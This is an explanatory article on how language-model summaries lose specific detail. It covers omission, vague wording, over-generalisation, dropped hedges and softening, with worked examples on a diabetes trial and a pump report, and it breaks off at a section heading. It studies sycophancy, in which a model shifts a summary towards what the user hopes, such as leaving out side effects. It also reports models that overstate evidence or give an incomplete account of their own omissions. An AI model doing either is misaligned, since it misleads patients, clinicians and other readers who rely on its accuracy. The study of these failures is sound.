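# How language-model summaries lose specific detail: over-generalisation, sycophancy and how to check for them

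## What a summary can lose

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise much of what people read. Web browsers offer LLM-written summaries of news articles, and researchers and doctors use chatbots to summarise papers. AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with little supervision, also use summaries. An agent's record of its work can grow longer than the model can process at once. Many agents then replace the record with a summary and continue from that, which is called *context compaction*.

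The *source text* is the document or set of documents that a model summarises. Summaries tend to lose *specific detail*, meaning a number, name, date, place, condition or comparison that narrows what a statement covers. Some of this loss is unavoidable. *InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) describes rewriting technical texts in plain language as inherently lossy, even when professional editors do it. A missing detail is therefore weak evidence that a summary is bad. The loss matters if it would change the reader's conclusion, and it may do so for one reader of a sentence but not another.

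### How a language model writes a summary

The model receives the source text and an instruction such as "summarise this", then writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it computes a score for every word in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a word and adds it to the text. Newer systems often generate intermediate steps before the final answer, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but they write those steps in the same way. This basic procedure has no checklist of the source's numbers and conditions, so a detail such as "may" or "26 weeks" stays in the summary only if the model picks words that express it.

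A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice of words is. The program divides each score $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before it computes the probability $p_i$ of that word:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A worked example in *GenAI and GraphRAG*, a course from the database company Neo4j, gives three candidate words probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at 2 they become 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. The ranking stays the same, but raising the temperature makes the lower-ranked words more likely. At 0 the model always takes the most likely word, though according to the programming site Real Python the output is still not fully repeatable. Some companies have also withdrawn the setting. For models that came out later than Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic's programming interface accepts only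 a temperature of 1.0.

The scores come from training. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text. *Preference training* then adjusts it to produce answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. Anthropic's documentation describes a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank two or more example texts and the training pushes the model towards outputs like the higher-ranked ones.

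Summaries can also be graded by a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater and can check far more summaries than people could read. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two texts expressed more certainty. They labelled the texts "Text A" and "Text B", with no sign of which was the original, then asked again with the order reversed. If the two answers picked different texts, they counted a tie. On 240 pairs that a panel of 129 people also rated, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, against 0.34 for the average individual (1 would be perfect agreement). The people disagreed a good deal among themselves, so a judge of this kind stands in for average opinion.

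### Five changes

The simplest change is *omission*, where a detail is dropped and not replaced. *Vague wording* replaces the detail with a phrase that the source supports but that leaves open which, how many, when or under what conditions. Trienes and colleagues show both in one sentence about an exercise study. In the original, arm-cranking with electrical stimulation of the legs improved the function of an artery lining in the arm, in both single and repeated sessions. GPT-4 simplified this to a claim that the exercise could "improve arm function", with no mention of single or repeated sessions. That phrase is arguably misleading, not just vague, since many readers would take it to mean strength or movement, which the original sentence did not mention.

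Trienes and colleagues had annotators with a background in linguistics write 1,000 questions about information lost when GPT-4 simplified 104 medical abstracts, each about one detail. Of these questions, 74.1% concerned details that the model had made vague and 25.9% concerned details that it had deleted. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the proportions may not hold for current models. But a vague detail is still easier to overlook than a deleted one, because the general phrase left in its place seems informative.

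*Over-generalisation* means that a claim in the summary covers more people, cases or times than the claim in the source. For example, "lowered blood pressure in women over 60" becomes "lowers blood pressure". The summary has dropped the sex and age of the participants, as well as the past tense, which tied the result to the people the researchers measured.

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "may" or "suggests". A summary can drop the hedge and keep the rest of the sentence, so that "X may cause Y" becomes "X causes Y". In a real case from Belem and colleagues, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation, among others, for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, paraphrased the report as saying that the disease was the cause. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the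 patient for a disease that the radiologist had only mentioned as a possibility.

*Softening* makes criticism, anger or a firm position in the source milder or more neutral. For example, a summary may say that a column "raises concerns about" a budget when the column calls it reckless. The summary can keep every figure in the column and still not show how strongly the columnist objects.

### The support test

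Vague wording and over-generalisation are easy to confuse because both replace something narrow with something broad, but only over-generalisation makes a claim that the source doesn't support. Suppose a drug eased symptoms in some patients for a few weeks during a trial. "The trial found some benefit" is vague but accurate. "The drug works" is over-general because it claims more than the trial showed. A vague sentence needs the missing detail restored, while an over-general one needs to be qualified or removed.

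In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on 41,331 news summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet produced in February and March 2026. GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences that made sense on their own, then labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable against the article. A sentence with even one unconfirmed fact did not count as supported. In the average summary, 82.8% of sentences were supported, 14.7% unverifiable and 2.5% contradicted. GPT-5.5's labels agreed with human labels on 94% of the 880 sentences that people checked. Xia and colleagues read through the failures and found few pure inventions. Most failures came from imprecise rephrasing or from background that the summarizing model had added.

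A summary's *faithfulness* is the share of its statements that the source supports. Vague statements can count as supported, so a summary made up entirely of remarks like "some benefit" could score 100%. *Coverage*, the share of the source's important details that the summary keeps, catches this vagueness, but somebody has to decide which details are important. Although Trienes and colleagues gave each document to two annotators and told both to imagine a patient who might gain from understanding the trial, the two agreed only moderately on which sentences of the original had lost something. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), a catalogue of errors, also makes importance depend on the audience. Coverage scores therefore probably deserve more suspicion than faithfulness scores.

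A summary that drops a hedge should fail the support test, since "may cause" does not support "causes". But a checker who looks only for the right subject and effect will miss the change, and Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from factual accuracy. Softened claims mostly pass the test. If a columnist calls a budget reckless, for example, the column supports a summary that says the columnist raised concerns about it.

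The test is inconclusive for *generics*, which are unquantified statements about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks", because their meaning is ambiguous. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) points out that "people benefit from a Mediterranean diet" can refer to some people, many or all. If the source reports a benefit in one group of patients, the generic is vague when read as "some people" and over-general when read as "all people".

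Peters and colleagues asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate how broadly research conclusions apply, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For conclusions in generic form, psychologists' ratings were about 0.3 points lower than laypeople's, and biomedical researchers' were about 0.5 points lower. ChatGPT-5's ratings were about 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek-V3.1's were about 0.5 points higher. An expert can therefore approve a generic as harmless shorthand when the public will read it as a broad claim. It seems safest to judge a generic by how its likely audience will read it.

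In the same study, human participants and language models chose the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of the humans chose "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred to begin with "This study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its responses. DeepSeek was closer to the humans, with 56% for "This study suggests", so not all models choose generics as often as ChatGPT-5.

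### Sycophancy as a cause

A reader can see all five changes by comparing a summary with its source. One possible reason for a change is *sycophancy*, a shift in a model's output towards what the user believes or would like to hear. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with the now-popular definition of sycophancy as a tendency to give responses that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

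A single summary cannot reveal sycophancy, because it may be bland or over-confident whatever the user believes. In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as a change in the model's answer caused by the user stating a belief. They test for it by asking the same question with and without the belief, so agreement that would have occurred anyway does not count. *Pander Score* (2026) adds that the change must exceed what any new evidence from the user would justify, since a model ought to respond to evidence.

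Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, define sycophancy more strictly. They require a cue from the user, a shift towards that cue, and a resulting loss of "epistemic integrity", which includes factual grounding, well-judged uncertainty and completeness. Politeness or warmth alone does not qualify. Requiring a loss makes sense for summaries because users can legitimately steer them. A pharmacist who asks about side effects should get a different summary from a parent who asks how often the injections are given. But suppose two people submit the same trial report with the same request, and one of them mentions having high hopes for the drug. If the hopeful user's summary leaves out the nausea and the other user's includes it, and this happens again over repeated runs, sycophancy is a fair description. The repeated runs are needed because random word choice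 alone can make two summaries differ.

### A worked example: dulaglutide

Dulaglutide is a once-weekly injection for type 2 diabetes. *Once-Weekly Dulaglutide for the Treatment of Youths with Type 2 Diabetes* (Arslanian, Hannon and colleagues, 2022) compared two doses of it with placebo in 154 patients aged 10 to 17. For 26 weeks, neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was getting the drug. Glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over the preceding months, fell by 0.6 percentage points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher one, and rose by 0.6 on placebo.

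Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, summarised the trial's abstract in a March 2025 test by Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. In its summary dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving glycaemic control, that is, control of blood sugar, in youths with type 2 diabetes. Set against the trial's own conclusion, phrase by phrase, the sentence looks like this:

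| Trial's conclusion | Model's sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg, once a week | No dose or schedule | Omission |
| "superior to placebo" | "effective" | Vague wording |
| Past tense, "through 26 weeks" | Present tense, no time limit | Over-generalisation |
| Better glycaemic control | Better glycaemic control | None |
| Youths with type 2 diabetes | Youths with type 2 diabetes | None |
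| With or without metformin or basal insulin | No mention of other treatment | Omission |
| No effect on body-mass index (BMI) | No mention of BMI | Omission |
| No statement about safety | "safe" | Over-generalisation |

The summary has the right patients and the right outcome, and "effective" passes the support test if it means "better than placebo for half a year". But the word is much less informative than the result. In the trial, 51% of the youths on dulaglutide got their glycated haemoglobin below 7.0%, against 14% on placebo. That is a large difference, but nearly half of the treated patients did not get below 7.0%.

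The time limit matters because glycated haemoglobin tended to rise again after week 26, possibly because the disease was progressing quickly, according to Gujral and Rapaport (2022) in *Pediatric diabetes update*. The rise came during another 26 weeks of the trial, when all participants knowingly took the drug. A summary that says the drug "is effective" leaves this out.

"Safe" is the hardest word to defend, though the abstract gives it some support. The trial's conclusion doesn't mention safety, but elsewhere in the abstract the investigators described a safety profile consistent with that in adults, with more stomach and bowel problems than on placebo. The conference abstract *Dulaglutide in Youth with Type 2 Diabetes (T2D)* reports nausea in 14.6% of patients on the drug and 7.8% on placebo, and vomiting in 15.5% and 3.9%. The symptoms were mostly mild and short-lived, according to the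 review *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists for the Treatment of Type 2 Diabetes*, and the share of patients with any adverse event was similar in all three groups. But only about a hundred youths took dulaglutide in the blinded phase, too few to rule out a rare harm. The review also notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the drug for patients aged ten and over. So "treatment option" is true, but it can still fail the support test, which checks a claim against the source text, because the evidence for it is the approval and not the trial.

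A parent who wants to know whether a weekly injection has shown promise for teenagers could do without the doses, the other medicines and probably the BMI result. The summary should still compare the drug with placebo, because "effective" on its own might suggest that dulaglutide had beaten the usual treatment. It should not call the drug "safe" without qualification. A prescriber needs almost all of the detail. The doses, the 26 weeks, the other medicines and the side effects all bear on whether and how to use the drug. The BMI result matters too, because drugs of this class often reduce weight in adults, and a doctor who expected the same in a teenager would find no support for it in this trial.

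Lack of space doesn't explain the loss either. The catalogue entry for the paper by Arslanian and colleagues has a two-sentence summary that omits the milligrams and the BMI result but keeps the weekly schedule, the placebo, the patients, their other medicines, the outcome and the 26 weeks. That summary has 35 words and the model's has 18, but most of these details fit in fewer than 18 words, as in "Once-weekly dulaglutide beat placebo on blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes."

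## Checking which details survive

The table for dulaglutide compared one sentence with its source, phrase by phrase. To check a long summary, or to compare several models, researchers turn the same comparison into scores. They split the source and the summary into single facts, then check the source's facts against the summary and the summary's facts against the source. "The trial followed 154 patients for 26 weeks" becomes one fact about the number of patients and another about the length of the trial, so a summary that keeps only one of them can get partial credit.

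### Two scores

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, write faithfulness and coverage as formulas. If a summary splits into $K$ facts, $a_1$ to $a_K$, and $C$ is the source text, then

$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}\left[\,C \text{ supports } a_k\,\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For coverage, which Zhou and colleagues call completeness, somebody first has to list the $N$ key facts of the source, $f_1$ to $f_N$. A fact counts as kept if at least one sentence $s$ of the summary supports it:

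$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[\,\text{some } s \text{ supports } f_i\,\right]$$

Vague wording lowers coverage but not faithfulness, because the faithfulness formula measures whether the source supports the summary, while the coverage formula measures whether the summary supports the source. If a summary changes "26 weeks" to "several months", the source still supports it, but a reader can't recover the exact figure from the summary.

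A model could get 100% on both scores by copying out the whole source, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without the summary's length. Zhou and colleagues guard against this with an extra score for conciseness, the share of summary sentences that contain at least one key fact. *SAUCE* (2026) instead fixes the length, scoring 200-word summaries of conversations against 20 facts, which allows ten words per fact.

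### A maintenance report

Suppose a technician files this (invented) report:

> On line 4, water pump B tripped at 74 °C on 3, 9 and 17 March, each time within 20 minutes of a restart. Pump A stayed below 60 °C. On 18 March I replaced pump B's filter, which was 80% blocked. The bearing has 0.3 mm of wear, and a new one arrives on 2 May. Pump B must stay at or below half load until the new bearing is in. The cost so far is €1,140.

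A model summarises it in six statements:

> The report covers the water pumps on Line 4. One pump has had recurring overheating issues. A technician has replaced a filter. A new bearing is due on 2 May. The pump should run at reduced load for now. The work has cost €1,140 so far.

The source supports all six, so faithfulness is 100%. Coverage depends on what happened to the 12 details:

| Detail in the report | Wording in the summary | Result |
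|---|---|---|
| Line 4 | "Line 4" | Exact |
| Pump B | "One pump" | Vague |
| 74 °C | "overheating" | Vague |
| 3, 9 and 17 March | "recurring" | Vague |
| Within 20 minutes of a restart | None | Lost |
| Pump A below 60 °C | None | Lost |
| New filter on 18 March | No date | Lost |
| Old filter 80% blocked | None | Lost |
| 0.3 mm of bearing wear | None | Lost |
| New bearing on 2 May | "due on 2 May" | Exact |
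| Half load at most until the new bearing is in | "reduced load for now" | Vague |
| €1,140 | "€1,140" | Exact |

Three details survive exactly, four survive vaguely and five are gone. If $E$ is the number of exact details, $V$ the number of vague ones and $w$ the credit for a vague one, then

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{E + wV}{N} = \frac{3 + 4w}{12}$$

Coverage is 25% if vague details get no credit, 42% if they get half credit and 58% if they get full credit. Giving no credit matches the formula above, because "one pump" does not support "pump B". Half credit seems fairer for a reader who only wants to know whether something is wrong. For the person running the pump, "reduced load for now" probably deserves less than half credit, since they still can't tell whether 70% is acceptable or when the limit ends.

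The choice of $w$, the weight given to partial coverage, can greatly affect the results. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to judge whether a summary covered each expected point fully, partially or not at all, and counted partial coverage as correct. This choice changed the results by less than 5% for summaries of news articles, but by about 30% for summaries of conversations.

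The number of details also depends partly on how the scorer divides them. If the three dates count separately, the report has 14 details and strict coverage falls to 21%. I would not read much into a difference of a few percentage points between two summaries scored by different people.

The summary loses more detail about the recurring fault than the table rows suggest. Pump B tripped three times at the same temperature, each time soon after a restart, while the neighbouring pump stayed cool. An engineer needs all these details together to suspect a problem with pump B rather than the whole line. "Recurring overheating issues" would be equally true of two trips in a year or a trip every hour, and of either pump.

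### What models keep from a conversation

Real summaries show the same combination of high faithfulness and low coverage. In June 2026 Zhou and colleagues published OmniCSEval, a test of 28 models on 1,800 conversations. The conversations include chats between friends, medical consultations, meetings and film scripts, and the longest have about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave each model the instruction "Summarize the above conversation", with no length limit and a temperature of 0. The models date from June 2024 to November 2025, so none is current.

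A typical key fact from a meeting is that a new remote control should sell for 25 euros. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged which key facts each summary contained and which of the summary's own facts the conversation supported. Some of the results, in per cent:

| Summaries by | Coverage, all conversations | Faithfulness, all conversations | Coverage, meetings | Faithfulness, meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
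| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 96.4 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 96.0 | 61.6 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 96.3 | 36.5 | 97.6 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat (a small model) | 42.2 | 93.3 | 19.2 | 96.9 |
| People | 39.1 | 81.6 | 15.1 | 80.8 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o score almost equally on faithfulness but differ by 22 points on coverage, so comparing them on faithfulness alone would miss that difference. Nearly everything in GPT-4o's meeting summaries was true to the source, but they contained little more than a third of the key facts. Across all 28 models, faithfulness ranged only from 91.0% to 96.4%, while coverage ranged from 42.2% to 81.7%. The scores do not distinguish facts replaced by a general phrase from facts left out entirely.

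Models that write intermediate steps before the answer generally kept more detail but were slightly less accurate. The version of Qwen3-235B that does this covered 68.9% of key facts, compared with 59.8% for the version that answers directly, but its faithfulness was 93.9%, compared with 95.3%.

A difference of 0.1 in faithfulness is too small to trust here. On summaries that graduate students had also labelled, DeepSeek's balanced accuracy at judging whether the source supported the summary was 0.871, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 22-point gap in coverage is large enough to trust, and DeepSeek judged coverage more reliably than faithfulness.

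### Who writes the list

The weaker part of a coverage score is usually the list of key facts. For OmniCSEval, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the lists, then reviewed them and rejected 4,759 facts as inessential. Four of the researchers checked the rejected facts and restored 1,659. The procedure had no step for adding facts that Gemini had not listed. If models tend to omit the same facts, a list written by one model will make another model's summary look more complete than it is.

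A small test suggests that summaries of a historical text can lose specific detail. For The Digital Orientalist's *Loss by Omission* (2026), Edward Ross asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft 365 Copilot in November 2025 to summarise Book 1 of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text in which a monk debates a Greek king. Claude's summary kept some names and numbers but dropped many others. It also replaced "Abhidhamma", which refers to technical commentaries on Buddhist doctrine, with "Buddhist philosophy". ChatGPT's summary left out the past-life connection between the king and the monk, a common pattern in Buddhist stories. Copilot's summary mostly covered the book's purpose and background and included very little of the story.

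None of the three mentioned an unnamed female follower, the only woman with an active part in the story. In January 2026 Ross gave Copilot its own summary and the source, and asked it to list everything important that the summary had omitted. Copilot correctly reported that almost all of the story was missing, but it left the woman out again.

Ross tested one text, with one summary per tool, and had no human summary for comparison. A person might well have skipped a minor character too. The failed check still matters because asking the model what it left out is probably the first thing most users would try.

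A list of names, dates and outcomes can also omit the detail that matters most. The historian Burzlaff examined ChatGPT's retelling of the testimony of Luisa D., who survived the Holocaust as a seven-year-old. According to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, ChatGPT left out that her mother had cut her own finger to give her dying child drops of blood. A summary that said only "The family suffered from extreme thirst" would pass a support test but would be a poor account of what she said.

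Checking is safest when someone who knows what the summary is for lists the important details from the source before reading the summary. A fluent summary makes its choice of details seem natural, so missing ones are harder to notice afterwards.

### People against models

Whether people keep more detail than models is less clear than either of the large 2026 comparisons makes it look. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found that people still write more informative summaries. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi-K2.5 between March and May 2026, on five kinds of source:

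- Chinese web novels
- research papers, for a lay audience
- sets of news articles about the same event
- recorded conference talks
- European Union laws, in 24 languages

For each of 1,820 sources, three people rated one human summary and five model summaries from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. The human summaries scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on average. GPT-5.4 and Claude led on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. In the overall rankings, the human summary placed above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of source. The human lead on informativeness and faithfulness held when the prompt and temperature were changed. The human summaries were also shorter, so their higher informativeness scores were not just due to length.

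The models might have seen the human summaries in training, since these were already public, so Liu and colleagues paid 81 people to write 120 new ones without AI tools. The human summaries' lead over the models' in informativeness and faithfulness grew for all five kinds of source. For research papers, the lead in informativeness rose from 0.34 to 0.43. I would put less weight on the new summaries of web novels than on the others, because the writers had only two hours per source and the novels may run past 100,000 characters.

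In OmniCSEval, by contrast, human summaries covered only 39.1% of key facts, less than half of GPT-5's share. The most likely explanation is that many of the human summaries were too short. In one of its collections of meetings, the average transcript has about 9,900 tokens and the average human summary has 106. Meetings in the test have about 20 key facts each, so a summary of that length has about five tokens per fact, which is too few to cover them all. In the medical consultations, where many of the human summaries are several times longer, they covered 81.8% of key facts, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5. Zhou and colleagues describe many of the human summaries as sparse or overly compressed.

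The studies also measured different things. The study by Liu and colleagues used informativeness ratings, which are overall impressions, and did not count how many details each summary kept. Its sources also included no conversations. Neither study tested how many details a person and a model would each keep if both had, say, 150 words, which is the comparison I would most like to see.

Background knowledge explains part of the disagreement about faithfulness. When Liu and colleagues checked summaries of research papers against the source alone, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models' scored 0.724 to 0.752. The human writers had added true explanations that were not in the paper, and their scores rose once the check also allowed evidence from the web. On the other four kinds of source, human summaries scored higher than the models' even without web evidence. Readers who want to know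 what a paper found may welcome the added explanations, but those who need a record of the paper should be able to tell which parts were added.

Liu and colleagues also gave their own unpublished paper to each of the five models and asked for an abstract that preserved its quantitative details. None of the five abstracts gives the rates at which human summaries beat the models', which are among the paper's main results, though the researchers' own abstract doesn't either. The models' abstracts also contain some errors that vaguer wording would have avoided. Claude counted eight linguistic measures where the paper has seven. Qwen reported a range of 0.08 to 0.13 for one fact-checking method, while the paper gives 0.04 to 0.13 for all four methods together.

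### Counting names

Names are easier to count than details in general. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) collected Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 novels and had nine models summarise the same books. They ran each model with and without the full text, and with and without Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries. Wikipedia's summaries had 8.94 named entities (people, places and so on) per 100 words. The models' averages ranged from 6.84 for the small Qwen 3.5 9B to 8.53 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.4 at 7.02.

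Most of the gap closes when the models are given the book's full text. With the text and Wikipedia's advice, they averaged 8.16 names per 100 words. They named people almost as often as Wikipedia's editors did (4.38 against 4.45), and most of the remaining gap is in other names, such as places (3.78 against 4.49). Most of the statistically significant differences came from the runs in which the models got only a title and an author and had to rely on their training.

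A summary can have a lower density of names and still keep as many of them. GPT-5.4's summaries were about a fifth longer than Wikipedia's, so they probably contained a similar number of names spread over more text. This is a weaker result than "models drop names", but readers still have to get through more general statements to reach each specific one.

### Claims that the source repeats

When a source makes the same specific claim several times, a simple count of facts does not show how a summary should treat the repeats. If a report gives the price of a bearing on five pages, a summary can give it once and lose nothing. But each of pump B's trips has its own date, so merging them into "recurring" deletes the dates, the number of trips and the gaps between them.

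A summary can also lose detail when it combines several sources that agree. Suppose one inspector records a pump's temperature as 74 °C, a colleague writes "above 70 °C" and a visitor notes that the pump was hot. A model may keep only what all three documents support, which is that the pump was hot, even though one document gives the exact figure and the others are consistent with it. A phrase such as "several reports mention overheating" also hides whether three people observed the problem or two of them copied the first.

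No study in this section measures whether a specific claim is more or less likely to survive when the source repeats it. The nearest evidence comes from a 2024 study of older models. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B sets of two to ten artificial documents, either news articles or conversations, each containing a known list of points. The models had to summarise either everything about a subtopic or only the points that the documents shared.

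When the models were told to include only shared points, the proportion of summary points that matched nothing on the expected list rose by about 10% for news and 4% for conversations. The researchers call such points hallucinations, but they found few outright inventions when they read more than 700 points by hand. In the news summaries meant to contain only shared points, more than 70% of each model's errors were failures to follow the instructions, mostly by including points that only one document had made. So these models often failed to tell which claims their sources repeated.

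Many of the other errors were generic statements. With the broader instruction, 62% of GPT-4o's errors on news and 79% of Gemini's were "pedantic", the researchers' label for points that are correct but add nothing, typically by restating the topic or offering a closing lesson. The label also includes overly specific explanations, so these percentages are upper limits for generic statements.

This doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the instruction and the list of expected points changed together. The news test by Liu and colleagues can't isolate it either, because its prompt told the models to report each shared fact once, in its most complete form. The results therefore don't show what models do without that instruction.

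It would be fairly easy to test directly how repetition affects which details survive. One could put the same kind of detail into a source once, three times or six times, keep the total length constant, and count how often it survived exactly, vaguely or not at all. I suspect repetition makes a model more likely to mention the subject but less likely to keep the individual values, because one general phrase can cover many of them. Until someone runs the test, it makes sense to check repeated events separately for their number, dates and range.

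### Where the detail stands in the source

A detail's chance of survival also depends on where it appears and who said it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measured how accurately five models represented each speaker's contribution when summarising European Parliament debates. The models systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate and represented speakers of languages other than English less faithfully. They represented left-of-centre parties better, mainly because they omitted them less often.

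Some of the omissions could reflect importance, because leading speakers in a parliament often come early. But the models covered the middle speeches better when they first summarised each speech separately, under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal, and then combined the results. The speeches were the same, so their content can't fully explain the omissions. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which working in steps helped with scientific papers but did harm with every other kind of text.

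Language models give the ending too much space when they summarise novels. According to Hicke and colleagues, Wikipedia's summaries spread their sentences fairly evenly over a book, while most of the models gave more weight to the final chapters, and more so when they had the full text. On a scale where 0 is the first page and 1 the last, the average position of the material was 0.54 for Wikipedia and 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference in averages is small, but GPT-5.4's summaries have a clear spike in material from the very end.

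Summaries that leaned towards the end of a novel could still cover the earlier chapters. GPT-5.4 skipped 17% of chapters entirely, compared with 22% for Wikipedia's editors and 45% for Qwen 3.5 9B. A model matched the summary sentences to chapters, with an accuracy score (F1) of about 80 out of 100 on four test novels, so the gap between 17% and 22% may not mean much.

For Qwen 3.5 9B, the researchers also looked at attention, the internal weights that set how strongly each part of the input influences the next word. They checked whether the chapter with the most attention was one that the summary sentence described. In *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, it was in 86% to 95% of cases, depending on the prompt. In *Rookwood*, which has 51, it was in only 25% to 33%. Length can't be the only factor, since *Kim* has 15 chapters and reached only 41% to 70%. The test covered one small model and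 four books, but the results fit the idea that a model has more trouble finding the right passage in a longer text.

Ratings of summaries also suggest that models lose more detail when the source is longer. When Liu and colleagues sorted research papers by length, humans outscored models on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third and 0.54 for the longest. In the 2024 tests by Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, going from two documents to ten cut the share of expected points that the models found by up to a third, while the share of unmatched points hardly changed for most models. Checking only for unsupported statements would have shown little difference between the short inputs and the long ones. A checker with time for ten details should therefore take several from the middle of a long source, as well as some from the opening pages and the conclusion.

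## Checking whether claims have become broader

Counting the details that survive in a summary does not show whether its claims have become too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee ran the largest test of this, collecting 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. Their set includes the dulaglutide sentence.

Peters and Chin-Yee started with 200 abstracts. Half came from four medical journals (*The Lancet*, *The New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*) and half from four journals that cover more fields, including *Nature* and *Science*. They took the 25 latest research abstracts from each journal, counting back from December 2023. They then added 100 full-length articles on clinical studies from the medical journals. So the 4,900 summaries cover only 300 texts, which the models summarised repeatedly with different prompts and temperatures.

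Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Claude 2. The other six, tested in March 2025, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. Newer versions have since replaced all ten.

### Three signs

Two experts in science communication coded the conclusions of every text as *generalised* or *restricted*. Any one of three signs made a text generalised. These pairs come from the study:

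| Change | Source text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Particular patients to a generic | Among patients having a hip or knee operation for osteoarthritis, aspirin "resulted in a significantly higher rate" of blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin | "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing clots after these operations (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats a day than avoiding caffeine | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them (ChatGPT-3.5) |
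| Description to recommendation | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "Government communicators should consider using more formal communication designs" (Claude 2) |

Generics and the present tense both broaden a claim, as in the dulaglutide sentence. Turning a finding into a recommendation broadens it further, because the researchers may have deliberately given no advice when their evidence was too weak to support it.

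The third change can do the most damage. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini models drafted updates to a treatment guideline for a rare lymphoma. Both tended to overstate the evidence, often calling modest effects "practice-changing". Gemini in particular often presented early-phase results as the standard of care. A doctor reading such a draft might offer patients a treatment that had passed only early trials.

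Deciding whether a conclusion is generalised takes some judgement, but the coders were fairly consistent. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, recoded 100 of the texts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Two ways of counting

Peters and Chin-Yee counted over-generalisations in two ways. Their overall count is the number of summaries with generalised conclusions minus the number of source texts with them. Their count of individual texts includes a summary only if it is generalised and its own source is not. If $B$ is the number of texts that a model broadened and $N$ the number that it narrowed, then

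$$\text{Overall count} = G_{\text{summaries}} - G_{\text{sources}} = B - N$$

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, a net increase of 45. When each summary was compared with its own abstract, ChatGPT-4o had broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of three.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall count. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13, so its total was only three lower than that of the abstracts even though it had changed the scope of 23 texts. The overall count is a reasonable way to check whether a model tends to broaden or narrow claims when choosing one, but anyone relying on a single summary needs to know how often individual texts change.

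Both counts also understate the problem, because the percentages are out of all 100 medical abstracts, including 20 that were already generalised and so could not become over-generalised on this measure. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the other 80, or 60%.

### Rates by model

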